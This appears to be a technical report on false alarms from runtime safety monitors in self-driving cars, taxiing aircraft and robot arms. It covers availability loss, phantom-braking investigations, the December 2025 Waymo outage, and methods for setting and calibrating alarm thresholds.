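Pulling over takes longer, perhaps two minutes to find a space, stop, check the system and merge back into traffic. It gets the car out of the lane, but the car has to steer to the kerb using the perception that triggered the alarm. This is less dangerous after a false alarm than after a correct one, because the perception still works. The car also needs a free space at the kerb, which is least likely in heavy traffic.

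An aircraft that abandons a landing climbs away and flies another approach, which might take 12 minutes. At 1.2 false alarms an hour, about 6% of three-minute approaches would be abandoned. The satellite-navigation limit of 4 × 10⁻⁶ in any 15 seconds allows at most about one false alert in 20,000 such approaches. Abandoning a landing also creates new hazards, including a climb close to the ground, conflicts with other traffic and a smaller fuel reserve. If false alarms were independent, the monitor would interrupt three approaches in a row only about once in 5,000 landings. But if low sun on the runway causes the alarm, it will probably cause another on the next approach, and the aircraft may have to divert.

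A request to a human operator may take only 20 seconds if somebody is free to answer. Until the operator responds, the car usually waits where it is, often in a traffic lane. The operator sees the scene through the car's cameras and may give the wrong answer.

A false alarm can do the most harm when no good fallback is left, as when a drone rejects a safe meadow and parachutes onto a road. Designers can avoid this by planning each movement so that a safe fallback always exists.

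### From false alarms to lost time

Availability is the share of operating time in which the system does its job. If a vehicle has $\lambda$ false alarms per hour of driving and loses an average of $R$ hours to each, every hour of driving comes with $\lambda R$ hours of recovery. The availability is therefore

$$A=\frac{1}{1+\lambda R}$$

If false alarms stop the vehicle 1.2 times an hour for two minutes each, $\lambda R$ is 0.04 and the vehicle loses 3.8% of its operating time. The table gives the loss for other recovery times at the same false-alarm rate.

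| Time lost per false alarm | Time lost per hour of driving | Share of operating time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 6 seconds | 0.2% |
| 2 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 3.8% |
| 10 minutes | 12 minutes | 17% |
| 40 minutes | 48 minutes | 44% |

Because $R$ is an average, a few long recoveries can dominate it. If 96% of stops last two minutes and the other 4% last an hour because someone has to fetch the car, the average is 4.3 minutes and the loss is 8%. The hour-long stops account for more than half of the lost time, but a typical recovery time, such as the median, would not reflect them.

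An average over a fleet can hide a similar imbalance. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* describes a recall of more than 6,000 trucks. Software in some of them reverts to the wrong setting for the radar's position, so the truck may brake for objects in the next lane. Paccar estimates that about six of the trucks (0.1%) have the fault. A false-alarm rate averaged over all 6,000 would look low even if those six were almost unusable.

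### Alarms that latch and alarms that clear

A self-clearing alarm ends when the monitor's score falls back below the threshold. A latching alarm stays on until a person or a separate check resets it. With the three-second false alarms above, the braking car loses about five seconds per alarm, or 0.2% of its operating time, if the alarm is self-clearing. If the alarm latches and a reset takes two minutes, the car loses 3.8%, about 23 times as much, with the same monitor and threshold. The taxiing aircraft's alarms were self-clearing. The car in CARLA is the extreme case of latching, because it never drove on after its first alarm.

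If a self-clearing alarm's score hovers around the threshold, the car may brake and release repeatedly. After a correct alarm, one low score can send the car back towards the hazard. The alarm can also fail to clear when the fallback is a stop, as with the car that halts in a patch of fog. A compromise is to release the brakes only after ten seconds without a flagged frame. This would raise the loss in the example to about 0.5%, still far below the 3.8% for a two-minute reset.

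### When the checker is less precise than the planner

Some false alarms result from the monitor's design rather than from unusual images. *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation* (Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević) studies a common design in which a commander perceives the surroundings and plans a path, and a monitor checks that path. The monitor separately computes where the road is free and approves the path only if it lies entirely within that space. Otherwise, it blocks the path and a backup system takes over. Designers keep the monitor simpler than the commander so that it is easier to make safe, but this makes its representation of the surroundings coarser.

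Suppose a car 2 m wide has to pass through a 4 m gap, and the commander plans a path half a metre off centre, leaving 0.5 m of clearance on the tighter side. If the monitor overestimates each obstacle by 0.7 m, the path appears to overlap one of them, and the monitor rejects a safe path. This would happen every time the car came to this gap, so waiting for several alarms in a row before triggering the fallback would not help. Mehmed and colleagues note that frequent rejections reduce availability and that sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision.

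Their solution is to send the monitor's free space to the commander, which then plans only within the area that both classify as free. In the example, the commander would choose the centre of the gap and the monitor would accept. Mehmed and colleagues used a model checker, a program that searches for violations of a stated property, to prove that false positives cannot occur in an abstract model of this design when its assumptions hold. One assumption is that no two parts fail at the same time.

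Even with the proof, the imprecision can delay the car. If the monitor overestimated each obstacle by 1.1 m, the gap would appear only 1.8 m wide, and no path through it would remain. The car would have to stop or go another way. An evaluator who counted only rejected paths would record no false alarms, although the car would lose just as much time. The abstract model contains no distances, so it can't predict how often this would happen. A fair test would therefore also count needless detours and stops that the commander plans itself.

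### Investigations of unneeded braking

The best public evidence on needless braking comes from driver-assistance systems. These are not assumption monitors, but the effect on the traffic behind is the same. The table gives the counts from three investigations of these systems by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

| Vehicles | Reports | Alleging a crash | Alleging an injury |
|---|---|---|---|
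| Tesla Model 3 and Y, driver assistance | 25,900 | 0 | 0 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord, emergency braking | 1,294 | 31 | 50 |
| Daimler trucks, emergency braking | 347 | 24 | 13 |

The Tesla figures come from NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed a four-year inquiry into slowdowns while cruise control or a more advanced driving feature was on. Typically, a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 miles an hour within one to three seconds, with nothing ahead, and the driver overrode the slowdown with the accelerator. Many complaints mentioned sunny weather and shadows on the road. NHTSA found no collisions and cited a low demonstrated hazard, but said that closing the inquiry did not rule out a defect.

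The Honda and Daimler inquiries concern emergency braking, which can be much harder. When NHTSA extended its Honda inquiry in 2024, owners and the manufacturer had reported 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents, excluding duplicates. Since there were more injury incidents than crashes, hard braking alone apparently hurt some people. A year later, a similar inquiry covered about 295,000 other Hondas, according to NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025). NHTSA says the system in the Daimler trucks may misidentify an object and stop the vehicle unexpectedly. One report about the trucks involved a death. The agency was still collecting evidence in April 2026, when it sent Daimler its *Information Request ID EA25006-01*.

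The formula for the gap helps explain the difference. If the following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, slowing by 20 miles an hour uses up 13 m of the gap, while a full stop from 65 miles an hour uses up 44 m. A driver following one second behind at 65 miles an hour has a gap of 29 m, which is enough for the slowdown but not for the stop.

The shares of reports with a crash (0%, 2.4% and 6.9%) are not crash rates per false alarm, because people are much more likely to report a crash than a harmless jolt, and nobody knows how many unneeded activations went unreported. Reports also depend on publicity. In the Tesla inquiry, complaints rose around the time of a recall and the opening of the inquiry. But the contrast between no crashes in 25,900 reports and 24 in 347 is hard to dismiss, since the same reporting bias should have led people to report Tesla crashes too.

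### People who stop responding

When a person has to act on an alarm, the detection rate depends on the person's response as well as the monitor's recall. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of hazards, but only 30% of its alarms are correct, as in the first example of this report. If the operator comes to answer only three alarms in ten and chooses them no better than chance, the operator and the monitor together catch 24% of hazards.

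The braking inquiries contain some evidence of this kind of adaptation. Tesla drivers usually responded to an unexpected slowdown by pressing the accelerator, which is right for a false alarm but would be dangerous if there were something ahead. Many Honda owners told NHTSA that dealers had described the braking as normal, which would encourage a driver to disregard it. According to *Honda Wins Phantom Braking Lawsuit Trial*, some owners stopped driving their cars, although they could have switched the system off with a button. Switching it off stops the false alarms but also removes the protection.

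This evidence is indirect because none of these reports shows how the same drivers reacted to correct alarms. To measure the effect, an evaluator would have to record how often drivers override correct alarms or respond to them too late, and compare those who have had many false alarms with those who have had few.

Remote operators could form a similar habit. If the right answer to almost every request is to drive on, an operator who approves them all without looking closely will seldom be wrong. The fallback then adds delay but little safety.

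### The San Francisco outage of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that it could go and waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed the answers.

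Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. These cars made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car in the rest. Requests began to rise well above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m.

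The stops add up to at least 53 vehicle-hours, but much of the harm fell on other people. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked firefighters on their way to a fire. A transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The largest number of incident reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, so the hazard continued after the mission ended. An availability figure for the robotaxis would not include these delays to other people.

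### When many vehicles fall back at once

The availability formula treats the recovery time as fixed. If vehicles share a pool of operators, however, the recovery time depends on how many others are asking for help. Suppose $N$ cars share $c$ operators, each answer takes $s$ minutes, and a car drives for $T$ minutes between requests. When all the operators are busy, the average wait is

$$W=\frac{Ns}{c}-T-s$$

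In an example with invented numbers, 800 cars share 20 remote operators, who take one minute to answer each request. At 1.2 false alarms per hour of driving, each car drives for 50 minutes between requests. About 16 operators are busy at a time, cars rarely wait, and they are available 98% of the time. If an outage causes every car to send a request after every five minutes of driving, the average wait rises to 34 minutes. Each car then drives for only five minutes out of every 40, so availability falls to 12.5%. Requests per minute of driving increase tenfold, and the time lost to each request rises from about one minute to 35.

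At this request rate, the 20 operators could serve only about 120 cars without a lasting queue. A company could add operators, take cars off the road early or reduce how often the cars request help. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco, but the company declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, told Reuters that regulators should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures (carried by Cyprus Mail as *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026).

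Cars also share physical space. Stanford CIS, a law school centre on internet and society, points out that some robotaxis blocked others, so the order in which they moved could matter. A car that handles its own stop in isolation can't solve that problem, and a test with one car wouldn't reveal it, because the car would get an answer at once and leave an empty junction.

### Were the stops false alarms?

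Waymo's figures don't show whether a car's request for help at a dark traffic signal was a false alarm, because that depends on the condition being monitored. If the condition is that the traffic lights work, the request was a correct alarm. If the condition is that the car can cross safely without help, the request was a false alarm whenever the car would have done so.

The car drove on after 96% of the stops, which may suggest, but doesn't prove, that most requests were false by this stricter definition. The remote assistant's answer may have made it safe to go, or the junction may have cleared during the wait. Waymo notes that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether help was necessary. It also says that some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so those stops may not have followed an alarm. But the count leaves out cars that waited less than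 two minutes, so there could have been more unneeded requests than counted stops.

Waymo's response suggests that it considered many of the requests unnecessary. It introduced a way to mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. It also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The evidence partly supports him, because too few people were available to answer the requests in time, whether or not the requests were justified.

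### Is a needless stop cheap beside a collision?

Many engineers accept false alarms because a short stop does far less harm than a crash. Honda made a related argument in court, that an imperfect braking system can still prevent rear-end collisions, and the jury found in its favour. The Tesla inquiry supports accepting false alarms when they cause mild slowdowns that a driver can override.

The collisions a monitor prevents have to be weighed against the needless stops it causes. Suppose a monitor prevents one collision per million kilometres and the car averages 40 kilometres an hour. At 1.2 false alarms per hour of driving, the car makes 30,000 needless stops for each collision it avoids. If each stop lasts five seconds, the total delay is about 42 hours, which most people would probably accept. At two minutes each, it is 1,000 hours. If one stop in 30,000 caused a collision as serious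 as the one prevented, the monitor would have no net safety benefit.

The argument is therefore strong when an aircraft slows down on an empty taxiway, or when a car brakes gently and recovers within seconds. It is much weaker when a car brakes hard in dense traffic, which can itself cause a crash, or when all the cars in a fleet stop for the same reason and wait for the same operators.

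## How should the alarm threshold be set when hazards are rare?

Suppose a car's monitor classifies each second of driving as a separate window, and one window in 100,000 is hazardous, or about one every 28 hours of driving. The monitor flags 95% of the hazardous windows and 1% of the harmless ones. In ten million windows, it correctly flags 95 of the 100 hazardous ones and wrongly flags about 100,000 harmless ones, which is about 1,050 false alarms for every correct one.

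The cause is the base rate, which is how often the hazard occurs regardless of what the monitor does. If half the windows in a test set were hazardous, 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. Even if the monitor caught every hazard on the road, it would still raise 1,000 false alarms for each correct one. With its recall unchanged, flagging only 0.1% of harmless windows would reduce the ratio to about 105 to one. For half of its alarms to be correct, it could flag only about one harmless window in 105,000.

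### Weighing false alarms against misses

Whether 1,050 false alarms are too many depends on what they cost. Let $p$ be the base rate, $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of a miss. Let $f_1(s)$ and $f_0(s)$ be the probability densities of a score $s$ among hazardous and harmless windows. For windows with this score, the expected cost of silence is proportional to $p\,f_1(s)\,C_M$, and the expected cost of an alarm is proportional to $(1-p)\,f_0(s)\,C_F$. The monitor should therefore raise an alarm when

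$$\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)} > \frac{(1-p)\,C_F}{p\,C_M}$$

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the score is in a hazardous window than in a harmless one. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the right side is about 10. At that threshold, an alarm is justified even though the probability that the window is hazardous is only about one in 10,000.

The rule assumes that a correct alarm prevents all the harm. If the fallback works only half the time, a correct alarm avoids half of $C_M$ on average, so the required ratio doubles.

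The next table uses the bell-curve model from the weather tests and assumes that one window in 100,000 is hazardous. Under this model, if a monitor catches 95% of hazards and flags 1% of harmless windows, its scores for hazardous windows average about four standard deviations above its scores for harmless ones.

| Cost of a miss, in needless stops | Required likelihood ratio | Harmless windows flagged | Hazards caught | False alarms per correct alarm |
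|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.01% | 60% | 16 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.08% | 80% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.5% | 92% | 560 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 2.4% | 98% | 2,400 |

For rare hazards, the threshold depends almost entirely on the product of the base rate and the cost ratio. A base rate ten times lower changes the threshold as much as a miss that costs ten times less. The base rate and the cost ratio are both hard to know. If delay is the only cost of a needless stop, a stop of two minutes instead of five seconds raises the required likelihood ratio 24-fold.

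A wrong estimate of the base rate does limited harm if the monitor is good. Suppose a miss is as harmful as 10,000 needless stops and the true base rate is one hazard in 100,000 windows, but the engineers set the threshold for a different rate. The table gives the total harm per million windows, measured in needless stops. The weaker monitor's mean scores for hazardous and safe windows differ by two standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92.

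| Base rate assumed | Four standard deviations | Two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 26,000 | 175,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (correct) | 13,000 | 72,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 21,000 | 91,000 |
| No monitor | 100,000 | 100,000 |

With the stronger monitor, the car is still much better off than with no monitor, even if the hazard is overestimated or underestimated tenfold. Overestimating it tenfold with the weaker monitor is worse than having no monitor, because the monitor then flags 16% of harmless windows. Lowering the threshold "to be safe" can therefore do harm, especially if the monitor is mediocre.

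The base rate also varies with driving conditions. If one window in 1,000 is hazardous in heavy rain, the required likelihood ratio is 0.1 instead of 10, so the car should accept many more false alarms while it rains. But rain usually changes the scores of harmless windows too, so the engineers would need to measure both densities again in rain.

The main weakness of the likelihood-ratio rule is its need for data. To compute the ratio, engineers must know how the scores are distributed in hazardous windows, and rare hazards provide few examples. Most practical methods limit one error rate directly and leave out the costs.

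### A quantile of normal scores

The simplest method sets the threshold at a high quantile of normal scores, such as the value that 99% of them stay below. It needs no hazard data, and SelfOracle used a version that fits a curve to the normal scores. The method limits false alarms to about 1% under the same conditions, but it doesn't limit misses. In the bell-curve model, a 99% quantile catches 95% of hazards if they raise the score by four standard deviations and only 9% if they raise it by one.

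Estimating extreme quantiles also takes a lot of data. To set a threshold for a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, engineers need well over 100,000 independent normal windows, or they have to fit a curve and rely on its tail for the estimate. SelfOracle's fitted curve missed its false-alarm targets in changed weather.

Some designers set the threshold by observing when the system starts to fail. *DeepGuard* (Hussain, Ali and Hong, 2021) used an autoencoder's reconstruction error in the same driving simulator as SelfOracle. The researchers set the threshold at 0.05 and observed that the car strayed from the lane centre and hit the roadside more often above this value. An alarm made the car slow down, brake hard or leave autonomous mode. The best version predicted 93%, 83% and 80% of the failures of three driving networks, and these actions prevented 89% of the predicted failures.

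These headline results include no false-alarm rate, so they don't show whether 0.05 was a good choice. A threshold of 0.05 would flag about 12% of normal frames on the gamma curve from SelfOracle's worked example. DeepGuard's autoencoder has its own error distribution, so its false-alarm rate could be much higher or lower. Engineers who used the same threshold with another network would have to measure the rate again.

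### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration also sets the threshold from recorded scores, but it gives an exact bound even for a small sample and needs no fitted curve. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used it for a robot arm in simulation. They recorded 50 successful runs, five for each of ten tasks, and took the highest score in each run. They then ranked these 50 values and set the threshold at position

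$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

counted from the lowest, where $n$ is the number of runs and $\alpha$ the permitted false-alarm rate. With $n=50$ and $\alpha=0.05$, $k$ is 49, so the threshold is the second-highest value. A run has a false alarm if its score exceeds the threshold at any time although the robot succeeds.

If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, so the probability that it does is at most 2/51, or 3.9%.

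This argument depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of the calibration runs and the new run is equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions meet this requirement. Lee and Har therefore rank whole runs rather than the frames of a single drive, which are correlated and not exchangeable, so their bound covers a complete task.

The guarantee holds on average over all possible calibration sets. For a given set of 50 runs, a calculation based on ranks gives a 28% chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds the 5% target and about a 3% chance that it exceeds 10%. A stricter target requires more runs, since $n$ must be at least $1/\alpha-1$. To limit false alarms to one in 1,000 runs, engineers need at least 999 successful runs, because the method can't set a finite threshold with fewer.

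### Fallback-Safe MPC

The same ranking method can limit misses if the calibration cases are faults. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, applied it to a taxiing aircraft and combined it with a controller that always keeps a safe stop possible.

The aircraft taxis in a flight simulator and must stay within 6 m of the centreline. A neural network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimates the cross-track and heading errors. Other sensors measure speed, and the method assumes they never fail. The perception error bound is 1.3 m for position and 7 degrees for heading. A wider bound would make the controller more cautious in normal operation, while a narrower one would trigger the fallback more often.

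In model predictive control (MPC), the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again. In this version it makes two plans each time, a normal one and a fallback, and both begin with the same action. The fallback plan may use only the measurements that stay reliable when the network fails. It must keep the aircraft on the runway for every permitted disturbance and every perception error within the bound, and end in the recovery set, the states in which the system can stay safe without the network. For the aircraft, this means standing still on the runway.

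The recovery plan has to exist before the alarm, as a simulation of a drone flying across a road shows. The drone's recovery set was the ground on either side of the road. One controller kept a landing on the near side possible, slowed down, and committed to crossing only once it had found a plan that reached the far side. Another controller looked for a landing place only after the camera had failed, and the drone came down on the road.

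After an alarm, the aircraft follows the fallback plan from the previous step, when the estimate was still within the bound. Sinha and colleagues prove that the aircraft then stays on the runway if the alarm comes by the first step at which the error exceeds the bound. The proof doesn't depend on later alarms, so calibration uses only one score from each run, the one at its first violation, which removes the problem of correlated frames.

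To collect these scores, Sinha and colleagues ran the aircraft 100 times with a supervisor that knew the true position and started the fallback at the first violation. In operation, the monitor compares its current score with the recorded fault scores and raises an alarm unless nearly all of them are higher. If a run has a fault, the probability of a miss is bounded by

$$P(\text{miss}\mid\text{fault}) \le \delta+\frac{1}{n+1}+\text{TV}$$

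where $\delta$ is the chosen tolerance and $n$ is now the number of recorded faults. TV is a penalty for differences between calibration and operation, and it is zero if the environment and the controller stay the same.

For example, suppose 49 of the runs had a fault and $\delta$ is 8%. The rule places the threshold at the fourth-lowest fault score. A new fault goes unnoticed if its score is among the lowest four of the 50 scores, including its own, which has a probability of 8%. The formula gives a limit of 10%, slightly more than necessary.

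Because the bound concerns only runs with a fault, engineers can collect faults quickly by choosing bad weather, as long as the mix of faults matches the one in operation. If one run in 1,000 has a fault and the monitor misses 5% of them, an unnoticed fault occurs in one run in 20,000. A lower tolerance for misses requires more recorded faults, at least 20 for 5% and at least 1,000 for 0.1%. With fewer, the monitor raises an alarm every time.

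In 20 simulated runs without a monitor or a fallback, rain began after 20 seconds, the estimates deteriorated at once, and the aircraft left the runway every time. Sinha and colleagues then tested the complete system in 900 runs that began in clear weather and could turn to rain, snow or other conditions of varying severity. The miss rate stayed within every limit they tried. They counted a stop as a false positive if the perception error never exceeded its bound during the run. The false-positive rate was close to zero for miss limits down to 5%. With a miss limit of 10%, no aircraft left the runway.

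These are strong results for so few calibration runs, but the false-positive rate pools all weather conditions, so the rate in rain alone is unknown. The test may also have been easy for the monitor. Heavy weather caused large errors and made the images look unfamiliar, so the autoencoder's score separated faults from normal operation well. In light rain, the score could rise while the estimates stayed accurate, and a threshold low enough to catch 95% of faults could then stop the aircraft often.

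Some of the stops were also unnecessary by the stricter standard that a stop must prevent harm. Sinha and colleagues calculated that more than 80% of the stopped aircraft would have left the runway without the fallback, so up to a fifth would have stayed on it. The method has no way to return to normal operation after the fallback starts, so each false alarm ends the run.

### Dividing a risk budget in aviation

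Navigation engineers set separate limits for misses and false alerts. The limit for misses is the integrity risk, which Yan, Song and colleagues (2026) define in *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* as the probability that, during a given operation, the position error exceeds an alert limit while the system still counts as available and no effective warning comes in time. Calculating it requires assumptions about ordinary errors, how they depend on each other, which faults can occur and how likely each is.

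The engineers first list the possible faults and divide the permitted false-alert probability among the tests for them, which sets the thresholds. They then divide the permitted integrity risk among the faults. For each fault, they calculate the largest position error that its test could miss with more than the permitted probability. The largest of these errors, plus a margin for ordinary noise, is the protection level. If it exceeds the alert limit, the system signals that it is unavailable and the crew uses other instruments.

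Splitting the false-alert budget among several tests raises the threshold only slightly. For ten tests with Gaussian noise, a total budget of 4 × 10⁻⁶ leaves 4 × 10⁻⁷ for each, and the threshold rises from 4.6 to 5.1 standard deviations. The noise model matters more. In the satellite simulations in *Jackknife ARAIM* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2025), Gaussian models wide enough to cover rare large errors pushed the vertical protection level above 60 m when the receiver used both GPS and Galileo. A closer model of those errors kept it below 40 m, and the system could operate normally more than 92% of the time with an alert limit of 35 m.

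*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a camera that guides a landing. A neural network marks the four corners of the runway in the image, and a program calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. Four corners give eight pixel coordinates for six unknowns, so two degrees of freedom remain for a consistency check. The residual is the mismatch between the marked corners and where the corners should appear given the calculated position and orientation.

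In their example, the false-alert budget and the integrity budget are each 10⁻⁵, and each corner is faulty with a probability of 10⁻⁴. With noise of one pixel, the false-alert budget puts the threshold for the residual at about 4.8 pixels. Half of the integrity budget covers ordinary noise and the other half, 5 × 10⁻⁶, covers faults. A single corner is faulty in about four images in 10,000, so the monitor may miss at most

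$$\frac{5\times10^{-6}}{4\times10^{-4}}=1.25\%$$

of these faults. A fault has to shift the residual by about 7 pixels before the monitor catches it that reliably, and the protection level has to allow for the position error that such a fault can cause.

The design therefore depends on the base rate, which nobody has measured for this network. Satellite operators have long records of faults, but Beyer Bruvik and colleagues had to assume a rate for the corners. If the true rate were 10⁻³ per corner, the same miss rate would give a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁵ from single faults alone, five times the whole budget. Two corners would also be wrong at once in about six images in a million, which the four-corner check can't detect. That estimate assumes that the corners fail independently, but fog or a shadow could displace several together.

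The protection levels are large. In simulation, the level along the flight path was more than 700 m at a distance of 2 km from the runway, and the sideways and vertical levels were between 24 and 52 m, for a runway only 50 m wide. When another instrument supplied the aircraft's orientation, the sideways level fell to about 2.5 m and the vertical level to about 6 m. Using 30 reference points instead of four reduced the level along the flight path at 1 km from more than 400 m to less than 26 m.

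An aircraft with a sideways alert limit of 10 m could not use the four-corner system without that second instrument, even if the network marked every corner correctly. There would be no false alarms, but the camera would never guide a landing, so an evaluator should count the time the system is unavailable as well as the false alarms.

This third outcome lets aviation keep both limits. If the geometry or the noise makes them incompatible, the system becomes unavailable. A car monitor with one threshold has no third outcome. If the monitor from the start of this section had to stay below one alarm second in 100 hours of harmless driving, it would catch only about 28% of hazards. Meeting both limits would require a better monitor, because no threshold on this one would meet them.

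### What a new kind of shift does to the guarantees

Each method relies on operating conditions resembling calibration conditions in a different respect, so a shift absent from the calibration data weakens each method differently.

| Method | What it limits | Effect of a new shift |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile of normal scores | False alarms | No limit remains if harmless images get higher scores |
| Conformal calibration on normal runs | False alarms | The bound no longer applies, because the runs are not exchangeable |
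| Conformal calibration on faults | Misses | The bound weakens by up to the TV term |
| Integrity-risk budget | Misses and false alerts | Both limits can fail if the noise changes, and the miss limit also fails if faults become more common or new ones appear |

TV stands for total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose the calibration faults all came from rain and snow, but low sun causes one fault in five in operation and produces scores and estimates that never occurred in calibration. The TV term is then 0.2, and the limit on the miss rate rises from 10% to 30%. The true miss rate may be close to 30% if the autoencoder scores low-sun images as normal and misses nearly all of these faults, or much lower if it scores them as unusual and catches them easily. Sinha and colleagues note that nobody can bound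 the TV term tightly without further assumptions, so engineers can't use the formula to discover a shift they haven't thought of.

Lee and Har measured the effect on false alarms directly. They applied the thresholds from the 50 successful runs, unchanged, to 12 sets of altered tasks, with 500 runs in each. The alterations changed the positions of objects, their appearance or the surrounding scene. The robot's controller was π0.5, a model of the same kind as OpenVLA. Their own monitor makes four slightly altered copies of this model and measures how much the movements proposed by the copies and the original differ.

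The monitor's average AUROC was 0.866, and its balanced accuracy at the transferred threshold was 0.760. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that raise an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't, so random alarms would score 0.5. At 0.760, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to 48%. The monitor caught at most 57% of failures if false alarms stayed within the 5% target, and if it caught every failure, it raised a false alarm on 48% of successful runs. Lee and Har don't report the two rates separately, although the cost rule requires both.

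Their results for one change of scene show why a high AUROC doesn't make a threshold transferable.

| Monitor | AUROC | Balanced accuracy at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from familiar internal states | 0.948 | 0.682 |
| Error in predicting features of familiar internal states | 0.927 | 0.760 |
| Spread of proposed gripper paths | 0.888 | 0.772 |
| Disagreement between altered copies | 0.823 | 0.727 |

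The monitor with the best AUROC (0.948) had the worst balanced accuracy of the four. If its scores were normally distributed, that AUROC would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.87 at the best threshold, so the monitor ranked runs well but its threshold was in the wrong place. Lee and Har mark this result as one in which the monitor either missed more than 60% of failures or raised a false alarm on more than 60% of successful runs.

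Balanced accuracy also assumes how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. It is highest at the threshold where the likelihood ratio is 1, which minimizes expected loss only if a miss is $(1-p)/p$ times as bad as a false alarm, where $p$ is the fraction of cases with a hazard. In one set of altered tasks, the robot failed in 11 of 500 runs, so a miss would have to be about 44 times as bad. For a hazard that occurs in one window in 100,000, it would have to be about 100,000 times as bad. Engineers who choose a threshold by balanced accuracy may therefore accept far more false alarms than they intended.

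On a real robot arm, Lee and Har calibrated their monitor with a green cup and tested it with a black one. Its balanced accuracy was 0.825. The method that predicts features of familiar internal states scored 0.908, although it had averaged only 0.630 in simulation. The real-robot test had 30 successes and 20 failures, so the difference between the two methods there is uncertain. Still, the change in their order from simulation suggests that engineers can't use a monitor's results on one kind of shift to choose a monitor for another.

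If engineers know the new conditions in advance, they can recalibrate for them. Sinha and colleagues needed 100 taxi runs to do this, compared with 40,000 images to train the network. Each run must include the aircraft's true position, so the aircraft needs a more accurate reference system during these trials. The calibrated rates give no assurance in unexpected conditions, and the fallback there has to be mild enough that frequent false alarms are tolerable.

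## Can closed-loop hazard rates be calculated from offline error rates?

Engineers can use error rates on labeled images to calculate how often a run ends in harm if they assume that the chance of a perception error depends only on the vehicle's current state, such as its position on the taxiway. This is useful because they usually have many more labeled images than test runs.

They first run the network on labeled images and count how often it gives each estimate for each true state. This table of counts is a confusion matrix. With a monitor, they need one matrix for images without an alarm and another for images with one. They then work out where the controller would send the vehicle after each estimate. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. If $\alpha(y\mid s)$ is the share of images from state $s$ for which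 the estimate is $y$, the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$P(s,s')=\sum_{y\,:\,f(s,g(y))=s'}\alpha(y\mid s)$$

where $g(y)$ is the controller's command and $f$ gives the vehicle's next state.

### A taxiway with three positions

In an example with invented numbers, an aircraft is at the centre of a taxiway, on the left or on the right. At each step, the controller holds course if the estimate is "centre" and otherwise moves the aircraft one position away from the estimated side. A wrong estimate at the centre moves the aircraft to one side. From the left, the estimate "left" returns it to the centre, "centre" keeps it on the left, and "right" sends it off the taxiway. The engineers have 10,000 labelled images from each position, and the two sides give the same counts.

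| True position | Estimate | No alarm | Alarm | Next position without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | Centre | 9,970 | 10 | Centre |
| Centre | Left or right | 4 | 16 | Left or right |
| Side | Same side | 8,990 | 10 | Centre |
| Side | Centre | 100 | 400 | Same side |
| Side | Opposite side | 100 | 400 | Off the taxiway |

Without a monitor, the alarm column makes no difference, so the engineers add the two columns. Let $c_n$ and $d_n$ be the probabilities of leaving the taxiway within $n$ steps from the centre and from a side. Both are zero for $n=0$, and each further step gives

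$$c_n=0.998\,c_{n-1}+0.002\,d_{n-1}$$

$$d_n=0.9\,c_{n-1}+0.05\,d_{n-1}+0.05$$

If the monitor is running and any alarm stops the aircraft permanently, the same method gives the probability of each outcome for a 100-step run starting from the centre.

| Outcome | No monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 1.0% | 0.035% |
| Stops although the estimate was correct | – | 8.8% |
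| Stops after a wrong estimate | – | 14.4% |
| Completes the run | 99.0% | 76.8% |

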